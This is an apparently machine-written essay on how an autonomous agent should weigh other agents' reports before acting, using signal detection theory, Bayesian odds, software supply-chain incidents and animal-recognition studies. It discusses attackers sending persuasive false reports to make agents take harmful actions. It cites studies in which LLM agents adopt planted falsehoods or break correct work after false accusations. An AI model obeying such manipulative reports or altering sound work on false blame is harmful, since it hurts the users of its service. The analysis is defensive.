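# Setting the trust threshold for acting on other agents' reports

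## The two errors in acting on another agent's report

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each step. In an LLM agent, a large language model chooses the actions and carries them out with software tools. Such agents often have to act on things they cannot observe and know about only from another agent's report. The *trust threshold* is how much support a report needs, from its source and its content, before the agent acts on it. An agent with a very low threshold is easy to manipulate, and one with a very high threshold ignores true warnings.

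Suppose an agent maintains a web service. Another agent, which scans published software for signs of attack, reports that somebody has tampered with a package the service uses and tells the maintaining agent to take the service offline. (A package is ready-made code that developers download from a public registry instead of writing it themselves.) The maintaining agent has not seen any tampering itself. It has only the message, what it knows about the sender, and its own logs, which look normal but might look the same if the package really were compromised.

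If the agent acts on a false message, customers lose the service needlessly. The sender may have intended this, since sending one persuasive message can be a much easier way to take a site offline than attacking its servers. The other error is failing to act on a true message, which leaves the malicious code running with access to everything the service can reach.

A *report* is a claim about the world that one agent passes to another, such as the claim about the package. In that example, the scanning agent is the *source* and the maintaining agent is the *receiver*. The receiver makes a *false acceptance* when it acts on a false report and a *false rejection* when it fails to act on a true one.

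People have made both errors with software much like the package in the example. On 23 July 2025, npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, removed the package Stylus because of a false acceptance. According to *When Vigilance Causes an Outage*, an article by the software-security company Checkmarx, a maintainer account linked to Stylus had published a different package that really was malicious. Somebody, or some automatic process, then marked everything associated with the account as malware, although the malicious package was poor evidence about Stylus itself. npm replaced Stylus with an empty placeholder, and for about 12 hours developers who depended on it could not build their software. Checkmarx adds that attackers could have offered the affected developers a malicious "workaround" during those hours, though no major campaign of that sort seems to have followed.

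3CX, a maker of business telephone software, made the opposite error, a false rejection, in March 2023. Attackers had put malicious code into its desktop app, and antivirus vendors were detecting the activity as early as 22 March, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*, a notice from NCSC Ireland, the Irish government's cyber security centre. TechTarget reported that one vendor's product, SentinelOne, blocked the app for about a week. Customers raised this on 3CX's forum, where moderators appeared to attribute it to a mistake by SentinelOne and referred them to that company. That explanation was plausible, because antivirus programs do raise false alarms, but in this case the detections were correct.

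Tampering is also too common for a receiver to dismiss reports of it without checking. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) described an attack on more than 140 npm packages, in which the attackers took over a single maintainer's account and then added a malicious dependency whose name imitated that of a popular date library. A receiver may have little time to act on such a report. In an attack on the AsyncAPI packages that July, described in a separate Microsoft notice (2026), the first download of the tampered stable version that investigators observed came 19 minutes after its publication. Taking an hour to decide on a true report therefore has the same effect during that hour as rejecting it.

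### Reports, instructions and actions

The scanning agent's message combines a report, "Somebody has tampered with the package," with an instruction, "Take the service offline." The two are easy to confuse, but the instruction claims the authority to direct. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) makes the same distinction for human conversation. A speaker who asserts something claims enough authority on the facts to expect belief, while one who makes a request claims enough practical or moral authority to expect compliance.

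Either claim can hold without the other. The scanner may be correct about the package even if it has no authority to give the maintaining agent orders, and the service's owner can order the service offline without persuading the agent of anything. A rule such as "never take instructions from strangers" therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who cannot order the service offline can still report something that, if true, would make taking it offline sensible.

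The trust threshold governs acting on a report, which is different from believing it. For a program, "believing" can be read as assigning a high probability to the claim, but a probability alone does not determine what to do. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with breast cancer screening, where a probability of only 5% may be enough to justify more imaging or a biopsy. A doctor who orders a biopsy at that probability does not believe that the patient has cancer. Likewise, the maintaining agent might reasonably act on a report it considers probably false, if ignoring a true one would be bad enough. It might also decline to act on a report it considers probably true, if acting would do a great deal of harm should the report turn out to be false.

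Recent experiments on LLM agents have needed a detailed definition of acting on a report. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) plants a false fact in a team of agents and has a judge decide, from one agent's response, whether that agent adopted it. An agent adopts the claim if it cites it as fact, builds a plan around it, or accepts it for even one component of a system. Quoting the claim as something another agent said, questioning it, or investigating it does not count. By this standard, a maintaining agent that writes "the scanner reports tampering; I am comparing the package with the published original" has not yet accepted the report. An agent that leaves the service running but tells its colleagues that the package is compromised has accepted it, which matters because the colleagues may now act on the claim.

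*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) distinguishes more sharply between what an agent says and what it does. In its test cases, an agent is falsely accused of causing a fault with work that is correct. The evidence that would clear the agent is outside the files it can reach, so even careful checking can't resolve the complaint. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. The scoring records whether the agent accepts the blame and whether it changes the correct work. A fixed sequence of later events then shows what breaks as a result of the change. An unwarranted repair can take down a working system, though an unwarranted apology alone may be harmless. The paper finds that LLM agents do damage correct work when falsely accused.

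### Why moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other

A receiver cannot always avoid both errors, because some false reports look better than some true ones. Suppose the maintaining agent scores each incoming report on how well supported it is, using what it knows of the source and how well the claim fits what it can see for itself. True reports will score higher on average, but a careful attacker writes false ones that score well, and an honest stranger's hurried warning may score badly.

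Swets and colleagues explain the consequence with a medical test. High pressure in the eye suggests glaucoma. In their made-up figures, normal eyes have readings between 0 and 40 and diseased eyes have readings between 10 and 50, so any reading from 10 to 40 could come from either. A doctor has to choose a cutoff, say 30, and treat everyone above it. Lowering the cutoff catches more disease but also treats more healthy people, because both groups have readings between the old cutoff and the new one. The maintaining agent's threshold works the same way.

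The receiver's *discrimination* is how well the scores separate true reports from false ones, and the threshold does not affect it. The table below shows how discrimination and the threshold each affect the two errors.

| Receiver | False rejections per 100 true reports | False acceptances per 100 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts nothing | 100 | 0 |
| High threshold | 50 | 2 |
| Middle threshold | 16 | 16 |
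| Low threshold | 2 | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 |
| Middle threshold, better discrimination | 7 | 7 |

The figures for the middle and low thresholds come from a worked example about memory for faces in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The high-threshold row mirrors the low one, and the last row follows from the same model, which assumes that the scores of true and false reports form two bell curves of equal width. The usual measure of discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the centres of those curves in standard deviations. It is 2 for the receivers with a high, middle or low threshold, and 3 for the one in the last row. A second measure, *c*, measures how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between the curves. A negative *c* means the receiver has a high overall readiness to accept reports, true or false. It is 0 for the middle threshold and −1 for the low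 one.

The further the threshold moves towards either end, the less each step reduces one error and the more it increases the other. Going from the high threshold to the middle one accepts 34 more of every 100 true reports and 14 more of every 100 false ones. The next step down accepts only 14 more true reports and 34 more false ones. Accepting the last 2 true reports means accepting the remaining 50 false ones as well. Swets and colleagues give similar figures for cancer screening, where a more lenient threshold detects 95 of every 100 cancers instead of 80 but raises false alarms from 20 to 50 in every 100 women without the disease.

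"Accept everything" and "accept nothing" each eliminate one error, so either can look safe to somebody worried about only that error. A maintaining agent that ignores all outside warnings will never let a liar take the service down, but it will also never learn from outside that its package is compromised. Both policies have zero discrimination because neither depends on the report's content or sender. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows how a test can miss this. Somebody with no memory at all would score 100% on a face-recognition test by answering "yes" every time if the test contained only faces they had seen before. Similarly, an agent that rejects every report would pass a security test made up only of attacks.

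Even a test with both true and false reports can mislead if it gives the result as a single percentage. With equal numbers of each, the middle-threshold receiver in the table is right 84% of the time and the low-threshold one 74%. The two are equally good at telling true reports from false, and their scores differ only because their thresholds do.

Only better discrimination reduces both errors at once, and that requires better evidence or better use of it. The maintaining agent might compare its copy of the package with the published original, or ask the scanner which lines of code it flagged. Adding another source may help very little. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated the benefit when a receiver with its own evidence also gets a yes-or-no alert from a second detector. If each has a *d′* of 1 alone, together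 they can reach at most about 1.3. If the second detector's *d′* is only 0.5, the maximum is about 1.08, barely better than the receiver alone.

Those are the best cases, in which the receiver gives the alert the right weight. A receiver that relies too much on a weak detector can do worse than it would have done with no alerts. One that gives too little weight to a detector much better than itself does worse than the detector alone. These calculations assume that the two parties' mistakes are unrelated. The experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review suggest that people mostly err by giving alerts too little weight.

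### Radar operators and epistemic vigilance

The distinction between threshold and discrimination comes from *signal detection theory*, which grew out of wartime radar. An operator watching a noisy screen had to decide whether a faint mark was an aircraft, and could either miss a real one or report one that wasn't there. After the war, the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan studied how people detect weak radar and sonar signals. Acoustics Today (2015) credits Ted Birdsall, William Tanner and W. W. Peterson, among others, with developing the theory there. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, the psychologist John Swets then adapted it to human decisions in general.

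Unlike radar noise, the sender of a message often has an interest in what the receiver concludes. Sperber and colleagues call the mental capacities that people use against the risk of being misinformed *epistemic vigilance*. They point out that other people are, on average, mistaken no more often than we are, so relying on their competence would usually benefit us. The larger problem is that their interests differ from ours and sometimes favour deceiving us.

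Vigilance, as Sperber and colleagues use the term, applies to both the source and the content of a claim. Listeners assess whether the speaker is competent on the topic and willing to share what they know with this audience. They also assess whether the claim fits what they already believe, and if it doesn't, they have to lower their confidence in either the claim or those beliefs. If a scanner with an excellent record reported tampering in a package that the service does not use, its record would count for little against the mismatch. Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself. They note that people walk through crowds without fear of collision largely because everybody is paying some attention to everybody else.

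LLM agents now work in teams, and some exchange messages with agents that other organisations run. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that these agents accept incoming messages without judging whether they deserve trust, and that the problem is pressing because Google's Agent2Agent protocol may bring together agents from unverified sources. They propose a filter that scores each message and blocks those whose scores cross a threshold. They choose the threshold by giving equal weight to the rate at which the filter blocks good messages and the rate at which it lets bad ones through. That is the right choice when good and bad messages are equally common and the two errors are equally harmful, but an agent that looks after a web service has little reason to expect either condition to hold.

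## Calculating the threshold from costs, prior odds and attack rate

To set its threshold, a receiver needs to know how bad each type of error would be, how probable the claim was before the report arrived, and how many senders want to mislead it. The severity of the errors determines how probable a claim must be before the receiver should act on it. The other two factors determine whether a report makes the claim that probable.

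### The break-even probability

Let A be the cost of a false acceptance and R the cost of a false rejection, in any common unit, such as money. Suppose the maintaining agent has read the scanner's message and now puts the probability of tampering at p. If it takes the service offline, the report is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)A. If it leaves the service running, the expected cost is pR. The two are equal at the *break-even probability*:

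p* = A / (A + R)

When the probability of tampering is above p*, acting does less expected harm than not acting. If a needless outage is as bad as leaving real tampering in place, p* is 50%. If leaving the tampering in place is four times as bad, p* is 20%, and if the needless outage is four times as bad, p* is 80%. The doctor who orders a biopsy at a 5% chance of cancer is in effect treating a missed cancer as at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

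A and R are the extra costs of being wrong. An outage costs something even when the package is malicious, so the general formula that Meyer and Kuchar use subtracts the cost of the correct decision from the cost of each error. For instance, if an outage costs 10 whether or not it was necessary, and an unstopped compromise costs 50, then A is 10 and R is 40.

The formula for p* includes nothing about the source, so p* does not change with the number of attackers or the source's track record. Those affect only how far a report moves the probability. An agent that raised p* after a wave of false reports would also demand stronger evidence from its own logs, even though the false reports had not made those logs less dependable.

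### How far a report moves the probability

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the report is if its claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the maintaining agent puts the probability of tampering at 10% before it hears from the scanner. That might be reasonable for a package whose maintainer has just lost control of an account, though it would be far too high for an ordinary package. Suppose also that an honest scanner reports 90% of real problems and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is then 0.9/0.05, or 18. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 18 gives odds of 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. With a prior of 1%, the same alarm would raise the probability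 to only about 15%.

Now suppose that a share *a* of sources are attackers who always send the alarm, and that the receiver cannot tell them from honest scanners. If the package really is malicious, an alarm arrives with probability 0.9(1 − a) + a. If it is not, an alarm arrives with probability 0.05(1 − a) + a. Simplifying both gives:

likelihood ratio = (0.9 + 0.1a) / (0.05 + 0.95a)

The table shows the result for 1,000 packages, 100 of them malicious, with one source watching each.

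| Share of sources that are attackers | True alarms | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Probability of tampering after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 45 | 18 | 67% |
| 5% | 91 | 88 | 9.3 | 51% |
| 10% | 91 | 131 | 6.3 | 41% |
| 20% | 92 | 216 | 3.8 | 30% |
| 50% | 95 | 473 | 1.8 | 17% |

The first few attackers account for most of the loss in the alarms' reliability. Honest scanners raise so few false alarms that replacing 5% of them with attackers nearly doubles the number of false alarms. Because attackers send an alarm every time, that 5% of sources produces about 28% of all alarms. More accurate honest scanners would help, but even if they never made a mistake, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/a, which is 20 when attackers are 5% of sources and 5 when they are 20%.

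If a false rejection and a false acceptance cost the same, acting on an alarm is worthwhile only while attackers make up less than about 5.3% of sources. If a false rejection costs four times as much, the limit rises to about 39%, at which point attackers send more than 80% of all alarms. Acting on alarms is still justified up to that limit because four needless outages do no more harm than one unstopped compromise. Anyone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks outages are worse than that, and should change A. The result assumes that the attackers' share stays the same once they discover that their alarms work.

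### Graded evidence

So far the receiver has known only that an alarm arrived. Usually it knows more, such as which lines of code the scanner flagged and whether they exist, and can give each report a score. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more common that score is among true reports than among false ones. The receiver minimises its expected cost by accepting reports whose likelihood ratio is above a criterion, usually written β:

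β = (A / R) × (number of false reports / number of true reports)

If the scores of true and false reports form two bell curves of equal width, this criterion has a simple position. Turner, Spike and Magrath (2023), in *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, derive it for animals deciding whether to flee. Measured from the midpoint between the curves, their result is:

c = ln β / d′

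Here ln is the natural logarithm. Turner and colleagues call a strict threshold (positive *c*) "fastidious" and a lenient one "gullible", and either can be the right choice.

When 20% of sources are attackers, the receiver gets 216 false alarms for every 92 true ones, so β is about 2.35 if both kinds of error cost the same. If *d′* is 2, *c* is about 0.43, and the receiver rejects 28% of true reports and accepts 8% of false ones. If rejecting a true report costs four times as much as accepting a false one, β falls to 0.59 and *c* to about −0.27. The receiver then rejects 10% of true reports and accepts 23% of false ones.

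The score is valuable even though it is imperfect. With equal costs, acting on every alarm in this example produces 216 errors per 1,000 packages, and ignoring every alarm produces 92. Using the score with the best threshold produces about 43. (These counts leave out the few malicious packages that no source reports, which are the same under all three rules.)

Because the formula divides by *d′*, a receiver that is worse at telling true reports from false should set its threshold further from the midpoint. If *d′* in this example were only 0.5, *c* would be about 1.7 and the agent would reject 93 of every 100 true reports, nearly ignoring the scanner.

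The same arithmetic applies when the receiver's own evidence has a score and the report is a simple yes or no. Meyer and Kuchar work through a case in which the receiver and an alert each have a *d′* of 1, and a false acceptance costs half as much as a false rejection. Without the alert, the receiver should act on its own evidence above a threshold of −0.69. The threshold should drop to −1.32 if the alert sounds and rise to 0.31 if it stays silent. Slightly odd logs might therefore justify the maintaining agent taking the service offline after an alarm, but not without one. The alarm roughly halves the likelihood ratio that the receiver's own evidence must reach, and silence multiplies it by about 2.7. These two factors depend only on the alert's accuracy, not on the costs.

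### When to ignore every report or accept every one

Sometimes the best rule doesn't depend on the report's contents. Suppose again that the maintaining agent knows only that an alarm arrived. Even if every source is honest, the alarm raises the probability of tampering to at most 67%. If a false acceptance is more than twice as bad as a false rejection, p* is above 67%, so the agent should never take the service offline on the alarm alone.

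At the other extreme, suppose a false rejection costs more than nine times as much as a false acceptance. Then p* is below the 10% prior, and the agent should act on any alarm, even one from a known attacker, because a worthless alarm leaves the probability at 10%. Only honest scanners are ever silent in this example, and their silence lowers the probability to about 1.2%. The agent should therefore keep the service online when there is no alarm, unless a false rejection costs more than about 85 times as much as a false acceptance.

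Accepting everything can also be best when false claims are rare. Common cuckoos lay their eggs in the nests of reed warblers, and the cuckoo chick throws out the warblers' own young. A warbler that tries to remove cuckoo eggs will sometimes remove one of its own by mistake. Lindholm (1999), in *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism*, calculated that if cuckoos lay in 1% of nests, a warbler that mistakenly removes its own egg in more than about 0.5% of nests without a cuckoo egg would do better to accept every egg. This limit is low because few nests contain a cuckoo egg and because the calculation uses cuckoo eggs that resemble the warblers' own, which warblers detect only 19% of the time. Liebert and Starks (2004), in *The action component of recognition systems*, therefore warn against inferring that an animal that accepts everything cannot tell the difference.

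A source may also be worth ignoring because it set its own threshold for different costs. The scanner's 90% and 5%, for instance, would both be higher if its threshold were more lenient. In Turner and colleagues' model, an animal benefits most from another species' alarm calls when the two are similarly vulnerable to the same predators. A more vulnerable caller raises too many alarms for a less vulnerable listener. They cite hornbills, which respond to monkeys' eagle alarms but not to their leopard alarms; leopards seldom threaten hornbills.

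In the model, more predators normally make an animal quicker to flee, but if predators are very common, an animal that flees from every alarm uses up energy it cannot replace, so it does better to ignore more alarms and keep feeding. The formula for p* assumes that A and R stay the same from one report to the next, which may not hold for a receiver that acts repeatedly. For a web service, the tenth outage in a week may cost much more than the first, so the agent maintaining it would have to recalculate A as outages accumulate.

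### Field tests with guard bees and cuckoo hosts

In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve applied this reasoning to animals that must decide whom to accept. *Signal detection, acceptance thresholds and the evolution of animal recognition systems* (Suarez, Scharf and colleagues, 2020) summarises the model. An animal compares a newcomer's smell or appearance with an internal template and accepts the newcomer if the difference is below a threshold. For an animal guarding a nest, the model predicts a stricter threshold when intruders become more common or do more harm, and a more lenient one when turning away a nestmate does more harm. Liebert and Starks point out that the prediction about frequency can differ for an animal looking for a mate, because accepting one partner is a larger commitment. An agent receiving reports is more like the guard, since accepting one report doesn't prevent it from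 accepting another.

In *En garde*, Couvillon, Robinson and colleagues (2008) tested the prediction with honeybees at an apiary in Sheffield. Guard bees inspect arrivals at the hive entrance and attack bees from other colonies, which may have come to steal honey. The researchers placed 960 bees, one at a time, at the entrances of five hives and recorded whether the guards attacked each one within three minutes. The person recording did not know where each bee had come from. To create a sudden wave of robbers, they put sugar solution at the entrance of a nearby hive, whose foragers then searched the area, including the five test hives. The researchers started introducing bees again 15 minutes later.

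After the robbing began, the guards accepted 30% of intruders, down from 59%, and 52% of their own nestmates, down from 74%. If the two-curve model describes the guards fairly, they mostly became stricter (*c* rose from about −0.44 to 0.24) and improved little, if at all, at telling nestmates from intruders (*d′* rose from about 0.42 to 0.57). The increase in the number of guards does not explain the result, because it was only about a fifth and the first guard to meet each bee had also become stricter. The guards treated bees from the robbing hive no more harshly than bees from another foreign hive, which suggests a general change in threshold rather than a response to one source.

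The evidence from cuckoo hosts covers a much longer period. At Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire, cuckoos laid in 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985 but only 1% in 2012. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports experiments during those decades that added a model cuckoo egg to warblers' nests. When the egg looked different from the warblers' own, the birds rejected it at 31 of 42 nests in 1985–86 and at 11 of 59 in 2012. Nobody controlled the number of cuckoos, so another change over the same years could explain the fall in rejection. A general loss of aggression is unlikely to be the explanation, because the warblers' attacks on other enemies had not declined.

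A second experiment at Wicken Fen changed the apparent risk directly. In 1985–86, warblers rejected a well-matched model egg at 1 of 25 nests. They rejected the egg at 9 of 23 nests after a model or stuffed cuckoo had been at the nest for five minutes. The warblers' threshold evidently depended on whether they had just seen a cuckoo.

This second result did not hold once cuckoos became scarce. In 2012 warblers rejected the well-matched egg at 1 of 14 nests after seeing a cuckoo model and at 3 of 26 without one. In the 1990s Lindholm also found that showing warblers a stuffed cuckoo made no difference at two sites with almost no parasitism. At one of them, even placing a stuffed cuckoo in the reeds for hours a day and playing recorded calls had no effect. One possible explanation, consistent with Bayes' rule, is that where cuckoos almost never lay, a single sighting may leave the probability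 of a cuckoo egg below break-even. But the birds might also not have recognised the stuffed cuckoo as a threat, and these experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of Lindholm's warblers did seem to recognise the foreign egg. They pecked at it hard, as if trying to break it, but then incubated it. This may be partly because the model eggs were solid and difficult to remove. Birds at one of these sites were more likely to reject real eggs that Lindholm had painted brown.

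In *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020) examined 361 papers that cited Reeve's model and found 45 that had directly tested a prediction. About 80% of those agreed with the model, 9% disagreed and 11% agreed in part. Reeve is an author of the review, which is not a formal meta-analysis. Most of the tests concern which way a threshold moves, so they offer much less support for any exact position.

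Receivers of reports can learn from these failures. Scharf and colleagues describe paper wasps whose nests had been invaded by a parasitic wasp. The model predicted that the hosts would become stricter, but they made more errors of both kinds. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may have been manipulating the hosts' ability to discriminate, which moving a threshold cannot repair. Other failures concern the score itself. Reeve's model assumes that birds reject the eggs least like their own, but *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) reviews experiments in which several species rejected brown eggs more readily than blue-green ones that differed just as much from their own.

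Ruiz-Raya and Soler also describe how an attacker can force a receiver to use a more lenient threshold. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that remove cuckoo eggs, and the magpies then accept more of these eggs. This is consistent with the formula for p*, where A is the cost of accepting a false claim minus the cost of correctly rejecting it. An attacker that punishes correct rejections lowers A and therefore the break-even probability.

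### When the estimates are wrong

An agent will rarely know its costs or the attack rate exactly. In the running example, a wrong estimate matters only if it changes the decision. If a false rejection costs four times as much as a false acceptance, an agent that believes every source is honest and one that correctly estimates that 20% are attackers both act on alarms. If the costs are equal, the agent that believes every source is honest makes 216 false acceptances per 1,000 packages, 124 more errors than the 92 false rejections it would have made by ignoring the alarms. Assuming 20% attackers when there are none leads to 90 false rejections instead of 45 false acceptances, or 45 more errors. Underestimating the attack rate is worse here because attackers increase the number of alarms the agent can get wrong.

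Precise estimates matter little near the point where the decision changes, because the wrong choice there adds few errors. If both kinds of error are equally bad, choosing wrongly adds about 3 errors per 1,000 packages when attackers are 5% of sources and about 40 when they are 10%.

Misjudging the relative harm of the two errors can be just as damaging. Suppose 20% of sources are attackers and the agent treats the two errors as equally bad, although a false rejection is four times as harmful. It ignores all the alarms, and its 92 false rejections do as much harm as 368 false acceptances. Acting on the alarms would have caused 216 false acceptances. If the agent believes false rejections are four times as harmful when the two errors are equally bad, it acts on every alarm and makes 216 errors instead of 92, the same 124 unnecessary errors as before.

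With a graded score, these mistakes cause far fewer errors. With equal costs and a *d′* of 2, an agent that sets its threshold as if all sources were honest when 20% are attackers makes about 64 errors per 1,000 packages, compared with 43 at the best threshold. The mistake therefore adds 21 errors, compared with 124 for the agent without a score. The threshold moves gradually as the estimate changes, so a moderate misjudgement no longer switches the agent from ignoring everything to accepting everything. In the studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, on tasks from quality control to reading dental images, people often adjusted their thresholds too little for the costs or for how common the signal was.

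If the attack rate is unknown, the receiver can choose a threshold that does not depend on it. *Expected loss analysis of thresholded authentication protocols in noisy conditions* (Dimitrakakis, Mitrokotsa and Vaudenay, 2018) does this for devices that must prove their identity over a noisy radio link. An honest device will get some responses wrong because of noise, and an attacker will guess some right. The paper sets the number of permitted errors so that the expected loss is about the same whether or not the device is honest, which minimises the worst-case expected loss.

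For the maintaining agent with equal costs, the equivalent threshold is the midpoint, where it misjudges 16 of every 100 true reports and 16 of every 100 false ones. If every source is honest, the midpoint produces about 21 errors per 1,000 packages, compared with 20 at the best threshold. With 20% attackers, it produces 49, compared with 43. The midpoint adds many errors only when false reports greatly outnumber true ones. With 50% attackers, it produces about 90, compared with 57 at the best threshold. These figures hold only while *d′* stays at 2, so they would no longer apply if attackers learned to write false reports that score as well as true ones.

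## How far to believe a source with no track record

The maintaining agent could give its scanner's alarm a likelihood ratio of 18 because it knew how often honest scanners catch real problems and how often they raise false alarms. A message from an unknown agent comes with no such figures, but the receiver still has to choose a likelihood ratio for it. A ratio of 1 means ignoring the message, and any higher ratio assumes the sender has some reliability that it has not yet shown.

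Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have disagreed about how far to believe a stranger. They call the subject *testimony*, meaning anything one person tells another, not only what witnesses tell a court.

### The dispute over the default

Thomas Reid held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Tyler Burge and C. A. J. Coady defended versions of this view in the 1990s. Reid's contemporary David Hume thought testimony deserves belief only because experience has taught us that reports usually match the facts. Elizabeth Fricker's "Against Gullibility" (1994) defends a later version of Hume's position, in which a hearer needs grounds for thinking that this particular speaker is sincere and competent.

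The best argument on Reid's side is that nobody could meet Hume's demand for evidence from experience that reports match the facts. Coady argues that the hearer's own experience is far too small, since most people have personally checked very little of what they believe about geography, history or their own date of birth. He adds that relying on everybody's combined experience would be circular, because the hearer knows about it only from testimony. Reid also argues that children have to believe what they are told before they can check any of it.

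Fricker replies that the hearer doesn't have to justify testimony as a whole. She accepts that children start by simply trusting. But adults have learned a great deal about when people lie and what they tend to get wrong, and she sees no reason for them to set this knowledge aside when a stranger speaks. A hearer should watch each speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and finding none after looking is some evidence that the speaker can be trusted. This makes her position less demanding than it first appears, but it depends on hearers being able to notice the signs.

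Burge argues instead that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend towards the truth, so the hearer may accept the message unless there are stronger reasons not to. A rational source may still have a good reason to lie, but Burge can answer that lying, unlike telling the truth, needs a special explanation. That answer is weaker for software agents, because an attacker can use a language model to write any number of intelligible messages for any purpose.

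Much of this dispute is about whether a hearer is entitled to a belief, and a receiver can decide what to do without settling that. Both sides agree that a reason for doubt removes the presumption of trust. They disagree about a hearer who knows nothing either way, and few receivers are in that position. Even if the maintaining agent has never heard of a sender, it may know how often warnings from unknown senders on the same channel have turned out to be true. It can use that record to set a starting likelihood ratio. Hume could accept this ratio, and Reid would let the agent lower it if the channel turned out to be full of liars.

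### Why trusting strangers usually works for people

The psychologist Timothy Levine argues that people in practice follow something like Reid's rule. According to his truth-default theory, people believe what they hear without considering whether it might be a lie, until something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive or a conflict with known facts. Levine thinks this serves them well because most people are honest most of the time. In a 2010 survey of 1,000 American adults by Kim Serota, Levine and Franklin Boster, about 60% said they had told no lies in the past 24 hours, and about 5% told roughly half of all the lies.

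People are also poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. In the experiments that Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed in 2006, people judged 61% of truths to be true, but also 53% of lies, which gives a signal detection *d′* of only about 0.2. With discrimination that poor, the best threshold accepts nearly everything or nearly nothing unless truths and lies are about equally common. If 5% of statements are lies and both errors are equally bad, the best policy is to believe everything. This is a problem for Fricker, because a hearer who watches for signs of lying but can hardly detect them gains little by watching. However, the experiments mostly test demeanour. Levine thinks that people usually discover lies later, from other evidence, and a software agent may be able to get such evidence before it acts.

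Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the work on epistemic vigilance, agrees that people usually benefit from accepting testimony but thinks they are less passive than Levine suggests. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people have capacities for *open vigilance*, which evolved mainly to let them accept more by helping them recognise good arguments, competent speakers and shared interests. Someone who lost these capacities would default to rejecting whatever did not fit their existing beliefs. Mercier therefore expects people to err more often by trusting too little than by trusting too much.

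Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, put numbers on the cost of too little trust. They simulated 1,000 people who encounter news, 5% of which comes from unreliable outlets. The people accept about 60% of the reliable news and 30% of the misinformation, which are approximate figures from experiments. The score for the whole population is the number of reliable items accepted minus the number of misinformation items accepted, for every 100 items encountered:

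0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 30 = 55.5

If nobody accepted any misinformation, the score would rise by 1.5, to 57. Each additional percentage point of reliable news accepted adds 0.95, so raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to about 61.6% improves the score as much as eliminating all belief in misinformation. (The paper reports that a one-point increase is enough, but with its stated parameters that is true only when misinformation is below about 3.2% of news.) Even if people accepted 90% of the misinformation they met, raising acceptance of reliable news by about 4.7 points would improve the score as much as eliminating that belief.

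Acerbi and colleagues also modeled a case in which accepting misinformation reduced trust in reliable news, and accepting reliable news reduced belief in misinformation. Even when the first effect was about 100 times as strong as the second, people remained more likely to accept reliable news than misinformation. In another version, accepting either kind of news made that kind more common. Misinformation became prevalent only when its effect was about 100 times as strong as that of reliable news, a ratio they consider highly unrealistic.

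Based on these figures, if everything from reliable outlets is counted as true, these people make 380 false rejections and 15 false acceptances per 1,000 items. If they accepted everything, they would make only 50 errors, all false acceptances. Accepting everything would be the better policy unless a false acceptance did more than about 11 times as much harm as a false rejection.

How far this applies to an autonomous agent depends on two assumptions. The first, built into the score, is that accepting a false item does as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good. Acerbi and colleagues defend this by arguing that one piece of reliable information could counter one piece of misinformation. They acknowledge that the model leaves out the possibility of a few extraordinarily damaging falsehoods. An agent that can take a website offline within seconds may act on a false report before the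 correction arrives.

### Who chooses to contact an open agent

The second assumption is that misinformation is rare. The estimates behind the 5% figure cover news that people in the United States and Europe consume online, classified by outlet, and exclude group chats and people's own posts. Acerbi and colleagues also say that the low rate partly results from existing efforts against misinformation. An agent that accepts messages from anyone may have no such protection, and the people and programs that contact it are not a random sample of speakers.

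Attackers can send far more messages than honest senders do, so an agent that looked only at the proportion of honest senders would greatly underestimate the risk. If 1% of possible senders are attackers and each sends 100 messages for every one an honest sender sends, attackers write about half of the messages the agent receives. The survey of American adults found a milder version of this pattern, in which a few people told a large share of the lies.

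Attackers also choose what to lie about. Suppose strangers send an agent 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false, and only 100 would lead to a costly action such as an outage. If 40 of the false reports are among those 100, then 40% of the reports that matter most are false, compared with about 1% of the rest. The overall rate of 5% would be a poor guide to either group, so a receiver is better off estimating a separate rate for each kind of action a report might lead to.

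Selection can also make a stranger's report more credible. Someone with no stake in a package probably won't write to its users unless they notice a problem, so an honest stranger who does write has usually seen something. The customers who raised the antivirus detections on 3CX's forum, for instance, were right. This reasoning doesn't apply to attackers, but it means that unfamiliarity alone is weak evidence against a report.

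Reid's defenders can accept all of this, because their rule is to trust unless there is reason for doubt, and a channel that attracts attackers gives the receiver such a reason. But the rule then lets an agent with a public address doubt nearly every high-stakes request it receives, so the rule does little to settle what the agent should do.

### Trusting and discounting in simulated communities

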